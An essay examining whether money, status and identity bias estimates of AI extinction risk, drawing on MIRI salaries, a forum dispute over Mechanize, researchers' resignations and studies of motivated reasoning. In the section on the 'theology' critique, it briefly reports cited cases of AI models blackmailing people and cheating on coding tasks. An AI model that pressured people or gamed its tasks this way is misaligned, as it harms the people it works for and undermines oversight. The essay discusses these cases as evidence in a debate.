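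Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists make more errors than others and says there are plenty of incentives to believe rosier conclusions. The point is only that *if* someone became pessimistic through faulty reasoning, hopeful corrections may be unwelcome. In the same collection of posts, Violet Hour sketches an argument for extinction and puts rough numbers on it, with a warning not to take them seriously. Given transformative AI, there is a 98% chance that people build superhuman AI systems with goals, a 7% chance that those goals would be fatal to humanity if achieved, and an 83% chance that the systems could achieve them:

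0.98 × 0.07 × 0.83 ≈ 0.057, or about 6%

Violet Hour admits being unsure how much of the 83% comes from a fear of hubris, since it would be very foolish to say that a highly capable AI couldn't kill us and then be killed by one. So a person with a low p(doom) can also feel a pull towards pessimism. The effect is small, however, because lowering the 83% to 50% would still leave a total of about 3.4%. Nearly all the disagreement with a pessimist is about the 7%.

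Identity can also affect a whole group. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has described social pressure in his circle to accept arguments for high risk. Such pressure could mislead people even if everyone in the circle reasons well in private. Suppose 20 people examine an argument for catastrophe, and half find it convincing and half find a flaw. If eight of the ten critics stay quiet, a newcomer hears ten people endorse the argument and two reject it. She might sensibly conclude that the argument is strong.

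A community of pessimists has a reason to discourage hopeful arguments, since its members fear that AI companies will use those arguments as an excuse to go faster. But one person's account of his own circle can't show how common this pressure is, and in other circles the pressure is against voicing worry. If Coxon is right about how senior staff at AI companies talk to the press, a newcomer listening to them would hear too little worry. In either case, the newcomer needs to know how many people examined an argument and kept their opinion of it to themselves, which is hard to find out.

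### Is pessimism a kind of theology?

Critics who accuse pessimists of a taste for drama often compare them to believers in a religious apocalypse. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a careful version of this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They call the pair's case theological because it builds theories about all-powerful beings that don't exist, supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning, explains them through parables, and concludes that humanity must either solve alignment or die. They don't use the word to mean wrong, and say they wouldn't apply it to belief in a flat Earth, which at least begins from observations. They also say the theory can't be tested.

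The comparison is about method and gives little evidence of why anyone would adopt that method. Barnett and his two colleagues warn that it is unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by calling them religious leaders. A pessimist could also question the motives of Barnett and his colleagues, who founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but that wouldn't answer their argument either.

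Resemblance to prophecy is weak evidence because a true warning would look much the same. If AI really were going to kill everyone, the first people to notice would have to describe a being more powerful than any that exists and rely heavily on abstract reasoning because the event had never happened before. They would probably be a small group whom most people found strange.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If, to use invented figures, a warning resembles prophecy 90% of the time under the benign model and 80% of the time under the hard model, the ratio in favour of the benign model is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13. A moderate who gives each model a weight of 0.5 should raise the benign one to about 0.53, which lowers her p(doom) from 0.50 to 0.47. A pessimist who gives the benign model a weight of 0.03 should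 raise it to about 0.034, which leaves his p(doom) at about 0.92.

A critic can reply that people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. These failures are a fair reason to start out sceptical of alarming predictions. They are weaker evidence about extinction in particular, because nobody would be around to record a prediction of extinction that came true. The record also mixes very different kinds of claim, and the failure of a forecast based on the Mayan calendar is little evidence against one based on how companies train AI systems.

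Barnett and colleagues' stronger argument doesn't depend on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems alien drives, and in an online appendix they cite cases of models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and producing antisemitic abuse. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. One reader replied that human drives would be dangerous enough, since a single superintelligent person with selfish aims could cause a disaster. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today is less reassuring than it seems.

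### The suggestion that fear comes first

Valentine, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, offers a more psychological explanation. The community is a network of people around the forum LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) recalls that his parents had lived through warnings of unbreathable air and collapsing populations. His father thought that people who couldn't face their own mortality projected that fear onto the world and saw ordinary problems as threats to existence.

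Valentine suggests something similar about pessimists. Suppose that some very intelligent people suffered as infants, before they had words or a clear idea of other people, and that the pain still affects how they see the world. They can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree that everything is terrible, they feel heard for a moment but not comforted, so they describe things as worse still. People like this could make one another more and more alarmed while each sincerely believed that he was describing AI.

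Valentine hedges this heavily. He isn't sure it is happening, doesn't insist on the details, and thinks there is a real concern about AI underneath the desperate tone. He had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He proposes that people reconsider in 2028 if things still look much as they do now. He also accepts that the explanation might be hard to disprove if it is false, and that people who are confident in their reasoning can therefore sensibly ignore it.

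His own memories fit poorly with the idea. When he joined the community in 2011, he found excitement and hope, with new groups starting around the world and talk of making humanity saner and spreading into space. If infant trauma made these people expect catastrophe, it is odd that so many were hopeful first. Different people may have joined since, or hope may have hidden their fear for a while. But members may also have become gloomier because AI advanced faster than their attempts to make it safe.

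Checking whether distress came before pessimism about AI could partly test whether it caused it. If it did, people who became pessimists should have been unusually distressed before they met the arguments. Those who were fine until then may simply be upset by what they learned. Even a clear result would not show whether AI catastrophe is likely, because a belief caused by distress can be true or false.

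### What pessimists say in reply

Pessimists can point out that many of them began as enthusiasts for technology. Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, says he spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. The hopeful community that Valentine joined suggests Yudkowsky wasn't the only one. This is good evidence against the idea that such people were always looking for an apocalypse. It is weaker evidence against the charge that they are attached to their past commitments, since someone who changed his mind young has had decades to become attached to his new opinion.

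Another reply is that the belief is painful and harmful to hold. Valentine reports that people in his community wonder whether it is ethical to have children who may not live to grow up, and see no point in saving for retirement. He also describes burnout. People don't usually choose to believe something that makes them miserable, so the pain counts against the simplest version of the charge, that pessimists believe whatever feels good.

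A painful belief can still bring status and belonging. A pessimist may lie awake worrying about AI but have made his closest friends and gained a respected position through that worry. Sacrifices made for a belief can also make it harder to give up. Someone who has spent his pension savings because he expected the world to end has a strong motive to avoid discovering that he was wrong. Whether the rewards outweigh the suffering varies from person to person, and nobody has measured either.

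Yudkowsky also rejects the charge of drama. When journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, he says that he has "a great distaste for drama" and that he remembers it isn't about him. He regards going mad in the face of doom as a cliché that a good author wouldn't write, and he refuses to write himself that way. He recalls a man who had believed he was about to build advanced AI and, after meeting Yudkowsky, agonised over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky rolled his eyes because he thought the man had found a new way to make the story about himself.

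Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the post, said that he had noticed himself "veering towards a certain kind of melodrama" about the risk. He tries to restrain it and has found Yudkowsky's attitude helpful. His admission suggests that the temptation exists among people who worry about AI, and it is better evidence than a denial would be because it doesn't flatter him. But he was describing how he responds to the danger and didn't say that melodrama had raised his estimate of it.

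The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's account, which explains how he behaves given that he expects catastrophe, not why he expects it. Someone can dislike emotional scenes and still find a sweeping conclusion more attractive than a messy one. One commenter suspected that contempt for drama could become a way of dismissing challenging information. Yudkowsky may be right about himself, but his own word is limited evidence, as is that of the Anthropic employee who said his shares hardly affected his decisions.

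## What happens when the two charges are exchanged in a real dispute?

In January 2026, Vasco Grilo reposted to the Effective Altruism Forum the essay by Barnett and colleagues that compared the case for doom to theology. Their company, Mechanize, plans to automate software engineering and eventually all valuable work in the economy. Over the next ten days, forum readers argued mostly about money.

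Nick Laing, who began the exchange, thought the essay's arguments were reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the writers' business depends on speeding AI up. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged Grilo to share the essay, replied that the logic "cuts both ways". Yudkowsky and Soares work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Bouchard said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. Bouchard wanted to show how easily anyone could accuse them of bias, and wasn't really making that accusation.

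### Checking the salaries

Both figures are correct and appear in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its US tax return for 2024. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a year-by-year page of the nonprofit's returns, lists $599,970 for Yudkowsky and $236,614 for Soares.

The older returns complicate the charge against Yudkowsky. He earned $103,120 in 2014, $125,000 in 2018, $188,233 in 2022 and $573,477 in 2023. So he warned about AI for years while earning between a sixth and a third of his 2023 pay. The 2023 raise can't have produced a belief he already held, though it may have made the belief harder to give up. MIRI also paid another employee, Edward Kmett, $599,902 in 2021, so it doesn't reserve such salaries for its most famous pessimist.

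MIRI's contributions had already fallen from about $25.8 million in 2021 to $595,907 in 2024, slightly less than Yudkowsky's salary. Predicting doom evidently wasn't bringing in much new money that year, although the returns don't show how hard MIRI was trying to raise any. MIRI ran a deficit of almost $5 million in 2024 but still had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of the year, enough for more than two years at that rate of spending, so changing its message wouldn't have stopped the salaries at once.

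### The evidence in the thread

Other readers soon joined in, among them Thomas Kwa, who had once been an intern at MIRI, and later Barnett and Yudkowsky themselves.

| Evidence | What it supports | What others answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies pay as much as MIRI or more (Kwa) | Yudkowsky and Soares gain little by staying pessimists | This holds only for people whom those companies would hire (David T) |
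| Work at MIRI doesn't prepare anyone for other jobs (Bouchard) | The pair depend on frightened donors | Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google (RobertM) |
| Barnett criticised arguments for AI risk before he founded Mechanize (Barnett) | Profit didn't create his view | Similar evidence clears Yudkowsky (Bouchard) |
| A donor gave Yudkowsky savings to fall back on (Yudkowsky) | He can afford to change his mind | If enough money frees people from bias, why suspect rich executives? (Bouchard) |
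| Yudkowsky has changed MIRI's mission twice (Yudkowsky) | He can change his mind and keep his job | His core views date from about 2005 (Bouchard, earlier in the thread) |
| Writing essays earns Barnett less than building his company does (Barnett) | He doesn't write for money | People will pay to protect the story they tell about themselves (Nick K.) |
| Some billionaires campaign for higher taxes (Barnett) | Peers sway people more than money does | Bouchard agreed and added the appeal of ideology |

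### How much money depends on the belief?

A salary overstates the financial motive, because a person who changed his mind would find other work. He would lose only the difference between his current pay and his new pay. If Yudkowsky could earn only $200,000 elsewhere, he would lose $400,000 a year by giving up his pessimism. He would lose nothing if another job paid the same $600,000.

Soares, by contrast, probably loses money by staying at MIRI. Kwa said that a researcher working on OpenAI's preparations for dangerous AI starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. He also said he had earned close to Soares's salary as "basically an unproductive intern". These are Kwa's own figures, but the conclusion holds if they are even roughly right.

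Participants in the thread disagreed about how much money Yudkowsky could make elsewhere. Barnett guessed that he could find another $600,000 job with moderate effort, although Barnett had reason to say otherwise. Bouchard doubted that Yudkowsky had the skills for an entry-level research post at an AI company. Another reader claimed that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to a company racing to build advanced AI, largely because it would help with recruitment. Grilo offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for such an endorsement, but the two never agreed on terms. The estimates were too far apart to establish whether Yudkowsky has a financial incentive to keep his views or to change them.

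The founders of Mechanize have a much larger sum at stake. Kwa thought Barnett would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded, and Barnett accepted that outsiders could more plausibly suspect him than Yudkowsky. Grilo made an interesting argument against comparing the sums directly. Economists often assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of what they can spend, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Compare a 1% chance of becoming 100 times richer with the certainty of becoming twice as rich. The average amount of money is almost the same (1.99 times the starting amount and 2 times), but the gains in welfare are very different:

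0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.05

1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.69

On this assumption the certain doubling is worth about 15 times as much, so a steady salary could influence someone's beliefs more than a small chance of a fortune. But the assumption may fit founders badly, because they have already shown a taste for long shots and because a billion dollars buys influence as well as comfort.

David T pointed out that both sides share a financial motive, since neither MIRI nor Mechanize would attract much money if people thought AI was a minor technology. He contrasted salaries at such organizations with what people can earn from strong views about malaria. The shared motive might explain why so many people in the field expect AI to transform the world, but it can't explain why some of them give the benign model a weight of 0.5 and others 0.03.

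### Did the belief come before the money?

Barnett's main defence was that he formed his views before he could profit from them. He cited hundreds of comments, posts and messages, going back to at least 2023, in which he doubted arguments for AI risk and proposals for a pause. As far as he remembered, he hadn't intended to start an AI company until very shortly before he did.

This is good evidence that his stake in Mechanize didn't create his opinion, but it can't rule out that the stake is preserving it. Suppose he gave the benign model a weight of 0.9 in 2023, and the evidence since then should have lowered it to 0.7. If his stake kept it at 0.9, his public record would still look consistent.

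Yudkowsky's views are also much older than his high salary. Bouchard accepted that he therefore didn't adopt them for money, but had earlier complained that they hadn't changed despite the success of modern AI systems. The age of a belief can thus help answer a charge of greed while supporting a charge of stubbornness.

Michael Dickens, another reader, offered a different defence. He believed that a donor had asked MIRI to pay Yudkowsky such a high salary so that he could afford to say AI wasn't dangerous after all. Yudkowsky replied that he had received a single gift of cryptocurrency, which didn't pass through MIRI, and that, as he understood it, one purpose was to leave him freer to speak or change his mind. Dickens amended his comment. The correction matters because Yudkowsky keeps the gift whatever he says but could lose a salary, so the gift weakens his financial motive and the $600,000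 doesn't.

Yudkowsky also said that he had changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he realised that alignment might need work, and told the main donor, who had been paying him to push ahead with building AI. In the early 2020s he announced that alignment research wouldn't be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the world. He concluded from this that he wouldn't lose his job over a third change.

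The change in 2001 is decent evidence, because Yudkowsky told a donor something that undermined what the donor was paying for. But both changes made him more worried about AI, so they show little about how donors who gave because they feared extinction would react if he told them they had been wrong to fear it. Kwa thought these donors would probably keep giving if Yudkowsky moved on to a finer problem, such as making sure that AI systems still respect human rights in a million years.

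### Peers and self-image

Barnett thinks people overestimate how much money affects opinions like these and underestimate the effect of their social group. He gave the example of billionaires who support higher taxes on themselves. Suppose a tax would cost a billionaire $50 million, and her support has a one in a million chance of deciding whether it passes. Her opinion then costs her $50 on average, and her friends' approval is easily worth more to her.

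The argument works well for opinions about public policy, where one voice rarely matters, but less well for beliefs that determine what a person does for a living. If Barnett became convinced of the hard model, he would have to consider closing his company, which would cost him far more than $50. The same would apply to Yudkowsky if he came to accept the benign one. An ordinary employee is somewhere in between. She can change her mind about the risk without affecting the share price, but may then feel she ought to resign.

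Barnett also argued that if he had wanted money, he would have acted differently, for example by keeping quiet or by founding a company that advertised its concern for safety while making AI more capable. Nick K., another reader, replied that this mostly shows that Barnett isn't deceiving the public. A person who is deceiving himself might give up a lot to preserve a coherent story about who he is. A founder may see himself as the rare person who understood the arguments for doom and had the nerve to reject them, and he may value that self-image more than extra income.

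Nick K. was speaking generally and didn't claim that Barnett was doing this. The objection is fair against anyone who treats financial sacrifice as proof of clear thinking. But if used carelessly, it makes the charge of motivated reasoning impossible to answer, because people can be accused of greed for taking the money or vanity for refusing it.

### When can an accuser reverse the story?

A commenter had made a general form of this complaint in a 2023 discussion of a survey in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the risk of extinction. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments like those Tetlock pioneered. The commenter said the two groups disagreed because people who work on AI safety have a giant incentive, in money and status, to exaggerate the danger. Another commenter replied that safety research wouldn't be among the best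 thousand careers for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous.

A third commenter objected that the explanation was too easy to vary. One can reverse it to say that AI developers play down the risk to protect their profits and reputation, or apply it unchanged to nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap, but wanted further evidence.

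The objection is right when the accuser chooses the motive after hearing the estimate. If a safety researcher at a nonprofit puts p(doom) at 90%, a critic can say that she needs to frighten donors, and if she puts it at 5%, a different critic can say that she hopes for a job at an AI company. Critics could find a motive for either number whether or not she was biased, so finding one is no evidence of bias.

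The objection fails when known facts show in advance which way a motive would bias someone. It is hard to see how the founders of Mechanize could profit from a halt to AI development, so anyone can predict the direction of their financial bias before reading their work. Soares's salary gives him a motive for pessimism, but the pay on offer elsewhere gives him an opposing one. The charges Laing and Bouchard exchanged were therefore not equally well supported, because the financial motive is clear in the founders' case and doubtful in Soares's, although this doesn't establish that money influenced the founders or Soares.

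A record of past conduct can also make one side's charge stronger than the other's. Laing said he generally disliked accusations of motivated reasoning but was happy to make them in extreme cases, such as tobacco companies and government propaganda, and he put companies that accelerate AI in the same class. Bouchard replied that tobacco companies have a well-documented history of shady tactics and that experts agree their product is harmful. Making AI more capable does not by itself make either true of AI companies as a group. Bouchard has the better argument here, because a reader who distrusted everyone with a financial interest in AI would have to ignore most of the people who know how it works.

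The part of the objection about nuclear war and climate change is weaker. If specialists in those fields have the same incentive to exaggerate, perhaps they all do. Somebody could check whether specialists in every field give higher estimates than good general forecasters do. Even if they do, the gap might be a selection effect.

None of this identifies a mistake in the essay. A reader called fergusq asked Laing which of its arguments or conclusions he thought were products of motivated reasoning. A charge of influence needs to specify this. A week into the discussion, Bouchard regretted that only one comment had dealt with the essay's substance.

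### People who gave up money

Some people have publicly acted against their financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take them away. He still deserves credit for the sacrifice, because his motives should be judged by what he expected to lose when he decided.

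More recently, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked there for four months and needed six for his shares to vest. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with earlier critics, especially at Google, most of whom stayed for years and cashed out their shares before leaving.

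These choices are strong evidence that neither man warned about AI for the money, and good evidence that both were sincere. A researcher who privately put the risk at 1% would probably have waited two months. But people engaged in motivated reasoning are sincere too, so a sacrifice can't show that someone weighed the evidence well.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon kept his shares in his previous employer, so he still has some financial interest in AI. That employer is OpenAI, which he also accused of gambling with people's lives. The shares will probably lose value if his warning leads governments to slow the industry down, but they could gain value if cynics are right that talk of extinction is good marketing. Until someone finds out how such warnings affect what investors will pay, an accuser can claim that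 the shares give Coxon a motive either to exaggerate the danger or to play it down.

Giving up money doesn't remove the motives of status and identity, and it can strengthen them. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes his interviews with Wired, Axios and CBS News. It also describes support from Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI and put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, a senior colleague at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. This was a large rise in status for a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models out of public view, and losing his shares made his story more impressive.

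All this attention came after he resigned, so it can only have motivated him if he expected it, and few people who resign with a post on social media can expect an audience of that size. A man chiefly interested in attention might also have told Axios a more exciting story. He said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that the industry is sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China.

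Identity is harder to rule out as a motive. Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and a week before he resigned he had switched from training models to researching how to make them safer. He may well have thought of himself as someone who takes the danger seriously, and giving up the money would have confirmed that self-image. But we would also expect the same behaviour from someone who had looked at the evidence carefully and was frightened by it.

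Someone who gave up shares and left without telling anyone why would gain no public status, so such cases would be better evidence against status as a motive. They would not rule out self-image as a motive, however, and they rarely become known. Cases of researchers who decide that the risk is small and turn down well-paid jobs in AI safety also rarely become known, because newspapers have little reason to report them.

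## Can motivated reasoning be told apart from an honest difference in starting assumptions?

Salaries, shares and sacrifices are some evidence of a person's motives. But to show that a motive changed her estimate of the risk, a critic would also need to know what she would have believed without it. That is hard to find out because people who disagree about AI often started from very different assumptions.

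### Two routes to the same belief

Suppose Maria and Tom both think the hard model is eight times as likely as the benign model. Their odds for the benign model are then 1:8, which gives it a weight of 1/9, or about 0.11. With the same illustrative probabilities as before (0.05 and 0.95), their p(doom) is about 0.85.

Maria started with odds of 1:16 on the benign model, perhaps because she thinks people rarely control anything cleverer than themselves. She has since seen evidence that is twice as probable under the benign model as under the hard one, so she doubled her odds to 1:8. Tom started at 1:1 and saw the same evidence, which should have taken him to 2:1. But his friendships and reputation depend on his pessimism, and his wish to keep them lowered his odds by a factor of sixteen, to 1:8.

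Maria: 1/16 × 2 = 1/8

Tom: 1 × 2 × 1/16 = 1/8

Without the bias, Tom's p(doom) would be about 0.35. The bias greatly distorts his estimate, but his stated view is identical to that of Maria, who made no mistake.

Watching how Maria and Tom react to more evidence may not help. If a new safety result is three times as probable on the benign model, Maria moves to 3:8. Tom should have reached 6:1, but the same sixteenfold distortion puts him at 3:8 too. Asking Tom where he started is not much better, since motivated reasoning can affect memory and he may sincerely recall having always been a sceptic.

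The same thing can happen to a moderate. One person with odds of 1:1 may have started at 1:2 and doubled her odds because of the evidence. Another may have started at 1:8, doubled her odds to 1:4, and then quadrupled them because she wanted comfort.

### Why the problem is general

Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, has shown that this problem doesn't depend on convenient numbers. His 2021 paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves that in a standard model of motivated belief, anyone with a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with no motive and different starting assumptions who would hold exactly the same beliefs after seeing the same evidence, whatever it was. Little returned to the problem in a 2025 article, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*.

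*Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, a preliminary note (Little, 2022), describes a person who wants her beliefs to be accurate but also likes some beliefs more than others. The mental penalty she suffers grows as her beliefs move further from what the evidence supports. Her best compromise is to take the probability that the evidence supports for each possibility, multiply it by e^v, where v is how much she likes believing in that possibility, and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

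With only two models, the rescaling cancels out when we take odds. Write O for her honest starting odds on the benign model, L for the likelihood ratio of the evidence in its favour, and d for e^v on the benign model divided by e^v on the hard one. Then:

her stated odds = (O × L) × d = (O × d) × L

The expression on the right gives the odds of an unbiased person who started at O × d and saw the same evidence. Tom's d is 1/16, so his unbiased equivalent started at 1/16, as Maria did. Because L can be any number, Tom and Maria agree whatever the evidence turns out to be. They still agree after a long series of findings, since d only multiplies the final product. The economist Zhongheng Qiao uses a similar model in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) and notes that moving the bias from the evidence into the starting probabilities leaves every final belief unchanged.

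This argument holds only if the observer doesn't know the person's honest starting odds. The biased person and her equivalent must agree on how strongly each piece of evidence favours either model, and neither can be completely certain of one model. The motive must keep the same strength and affect the total belief only once. If Tom's motive distorted his reading of each report separately, he would become more pessimistic even after a report that favoured neither model, and an observer who knew the report was neutral could detect the bias.

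With most news about AI, nobody can say for sure which reports are neutral. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that we can't tell whether a person responded rationally to news just by comparing her beliefs before and after it. We also need to know how she ought to interpret the news. If a pessimist's p(doom) stays at 0.92 after a model passes a safety test, he may be resisting good news, or he may think that a dangerous model would have passed the same test.

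Little's result means that a critic can't establish bias by comparing how pessimists and moderates react to the same news. It also means that a pessimist can't clear himself by describing starting assumptions that would justify his conclusion, because such assumptions exist for any biased person who fits the model.

### The trouble with older studies

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that the usual experiments often can't show that people reason from political motives. In these experiments, psychologists gave people on both political sides the same information and found that each side was more convinced by whatever suited it. Many concluded that political motives were responsible, but Republicans and Democrats differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true, so either difference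 could explain the result.

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, made a similar criticism of research on why Americans disagree about global warming. People who want accurate beliefs may still disagree about which sources are credible. Druckman and McGrath concluded that the studies couldn't separate motivated reasoning from this kind of honest disagreement, not that motivated reasoning is rare.

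An example about AI shows how large the honest disagreement can be. A company announces that its model has passed a safety test. Two readers both think there is a 50% chance that the company reports its tests honestly and a 50% chance that it would announce success whatever happened. They also agree that an honest test would succeed 90% of the time on the benign model and 20% of the time on the hard one. The moderate, who gives each model a weight of 0.5, expects an honest test to succeed 55% of the time. The pessimist, who gives the benign model 0.03, expects success about 22% of the time. After the announcement, Bayes' rule gives their trust in the company as:

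Moderate: 0.55 / (0.55 + 1) ≈ 0.35

Pessimist: 0.22 / (0.22 + 1) ≈ 0.18

The pessimist now trusts the company about half as much as the moderate does, though both reasoned correctly from the same announcement. To an outsider, the pessimist seems to be dismissing good news by attacking its source.

Researchers can try to remove this problem by measuring people's prior beliefs and allowing for them. *Bayesian or biased*, another paper by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, tested the popular idea that clever people are better at talking themselves into their party's view. It compared people's final political beliefs with those an unbiased person would have reached. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased answer, with little sign that their thinking magnified political bias. This is mildly reassuring about a dispute among clever people, though it doesn't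 show that any of them is free of bias.

Adjusting for people's earlier beliefs can also hide a bias. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that if an effect of political identity disappears after this adjustment, it isn't positive evidence of motivated reasoning, but a motive may still have caused it by shaping the earlier beliefs. If Tom's beliefs were biased years ago, a researcher who met him when his odds were already 1:8, and recorded that as his starting point, would find nothing wrong with his later reasoning.

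The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect beliefs about risk, notes that people who partly judge new evidence by what they already believe will still approach the truth, but more slowly than people who judge it independently. While researching *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd gave more weight to explanations based on earlier beliefs and came to think that discounting evidence that doesn't fit them is sometimes rational, at least locally. Pessimists and moderates may therefore be slow to change their minds for reasons unrelated to what they want.

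Lilley and Wheaton (2024) compared how far people changed their beliefs when they received a piece of information as fact and when they considered the same information as a hypothetical. People have less reason to defend themselves against something that may not be true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, especially when it was unfavourable. But an honest person might react the same way if she doubted the supposed fact, so the comparison depends on participants trusting the experimenters.

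### Giving people a motive at random

A cleaner way to test whether wanting something affects belief is to choose at random who wants it. If a coin flip could give Tom his pessimistic friends and Maria none, their starting assumptions would differ only by luck. With hundreds of people in each group, such differences would largely average out, and any remaining gap in beliefs would be due to the friends.

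In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) tested whether people accept flattering claims about their own side out of loyalty or because they know more facts that support them. Democrats and Republicans differ in both respects, so the researchers assigned people to new groups. According to ScienceUpFirst, a science-communication initiative, they recruited 1,400 Americans and found that people were more likely to accept information that suited the group they had just joined. Loyalty is the better explanation, because people had no prior knowledge of these groups.

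However, beliefs about AI can end someone's career, while agreeing with a flattering statement in a survey has no consequences. Loyalty to a group of real friends is also much stronger than loyalty to a label. These differences could make the bias in the AI dispute smaller or larger than in the experiment. Hubeny said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* that there are few effective remedies for the part of the problem that comes from motives.

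Dawson and colleagues also gave people a motive by using an unwelcome rule in the card puzzle described earlier. This had a large effect on how people searched for evidence, which matters in a field where people choose which arguments to check. But people may also honestly find an unwelcome rule less plausible, so an experimenter has to vary how welcome the rule is without changing how plausible it seems.

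Qiao's experiment most resembles the dispute over AI, because participants had to weigh two competing models. They saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer secretly chose a cart and one of its urns, then showed them a ball from that urn. Participants stated the probability that the ball had come from urn X. The carts acted as models, since the same colour could be evidence for urn X on one cart and for urn Y on the other.

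In half of the tasks, participants received the same payment whichever urn the computer had chosen. In the other half, they received more if it had chosen urn X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without changing the evidence. Qiao told them the chance of each urn being chosen and the mixture in each, so an observer could work out the right answer.

Hoping for X raised the stated probability of X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. More than 60% of participants averaged across the two carts, as a person does when she gives weights to the benign and hard models. Hoping moved their answers by about half a point. It moved answers by 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who considered only the cart that best fitted the ball they had seen.

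An example with invented mixtures shows why picking one model is riskier. Suppose each cart and urn is equally likely and the ball is purple:

| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Probability of X if this is the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| Cart B | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Cart A fits slightly better, because it produces a purple ball 55% of the time and cart B 50%. A person who picks the best fit therefore chooses cart A and says 27%. Now suppose hope makes X count 1.4 times as much in her mind. Cart B then seems to fit slightly better, so she switches to it, and the same hope pushes her answer up to 68%. Someone who averages the carts would say 43% without the hope and 51% with it.

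Someone who gives the benign model a weight of 0.03, or of 0.97, is close to relying on a single model. If she got there by choosing one model and ignoring the other, Qiao's results suggest that her wishes could have shifted her estimate a lot. But she may have averaged the two carefully and found that the evidence strongly favored one. Qiao also found that people who picked one cart gave more extreme answers even when they had nothing to hope for, so an extreme estimate can come from a habit of thought without any motive.

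### Arguing may matter more than belonging

Little and Nunnari tested for motives by changing the order in which people learned things. Order shouldn't matter to an unbiased reasoner, because multiplying odds by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2. It can matter to someone who learns halfway through which conclusion she wants, since she may treat what she learns afterward differently.

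In one study, Americans read reasons for or against ballot proposals that had supporters in both parties. They learned which party's politicians supported a proposal either before or after reading the reasons. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, an endorsement from their own party should have had more effect when it came first. Little and Nunnari found no such difference.

The same study reproduced several patterns that people often take as proof of bias. Participants were more persuaded by reasons that matched their earlier opinion or their party's position, and their own party's endorsement influenced them more than twice as much as a good reason did. But anyone who sincerely thinks her party usually supports better policies would behave this way. The older tests would therefore have indicated bias where the cleaner test did not.

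But the cleaner test can also miss a motive. If the motive just multiplies a person's final odds by a fixed number, as in Tom's case, the person will reach the same conclusion regardless of the order in which they learn things. The study counts against the idea that loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, but it can't rule out a motive that shifted their overall verdict.

The second study randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Biased reading can't explain the 7% difference, because people didn't yet have a side while they read, but it probably explains at least part of the increase to 12%. People who already knew their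 side drifted towards it as they read, and this accounted for roughly half of the increase.

Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If that is right, it should worry people who argue about AI in public, including those who argue that the risk is moderate. It also suggests that arguing against their own opinion now and then would help. However, the study's participants were online volunteers with no long history with the proposals, so the findings may not carry over to someone who chose her own side and has argued about AI for ten years.

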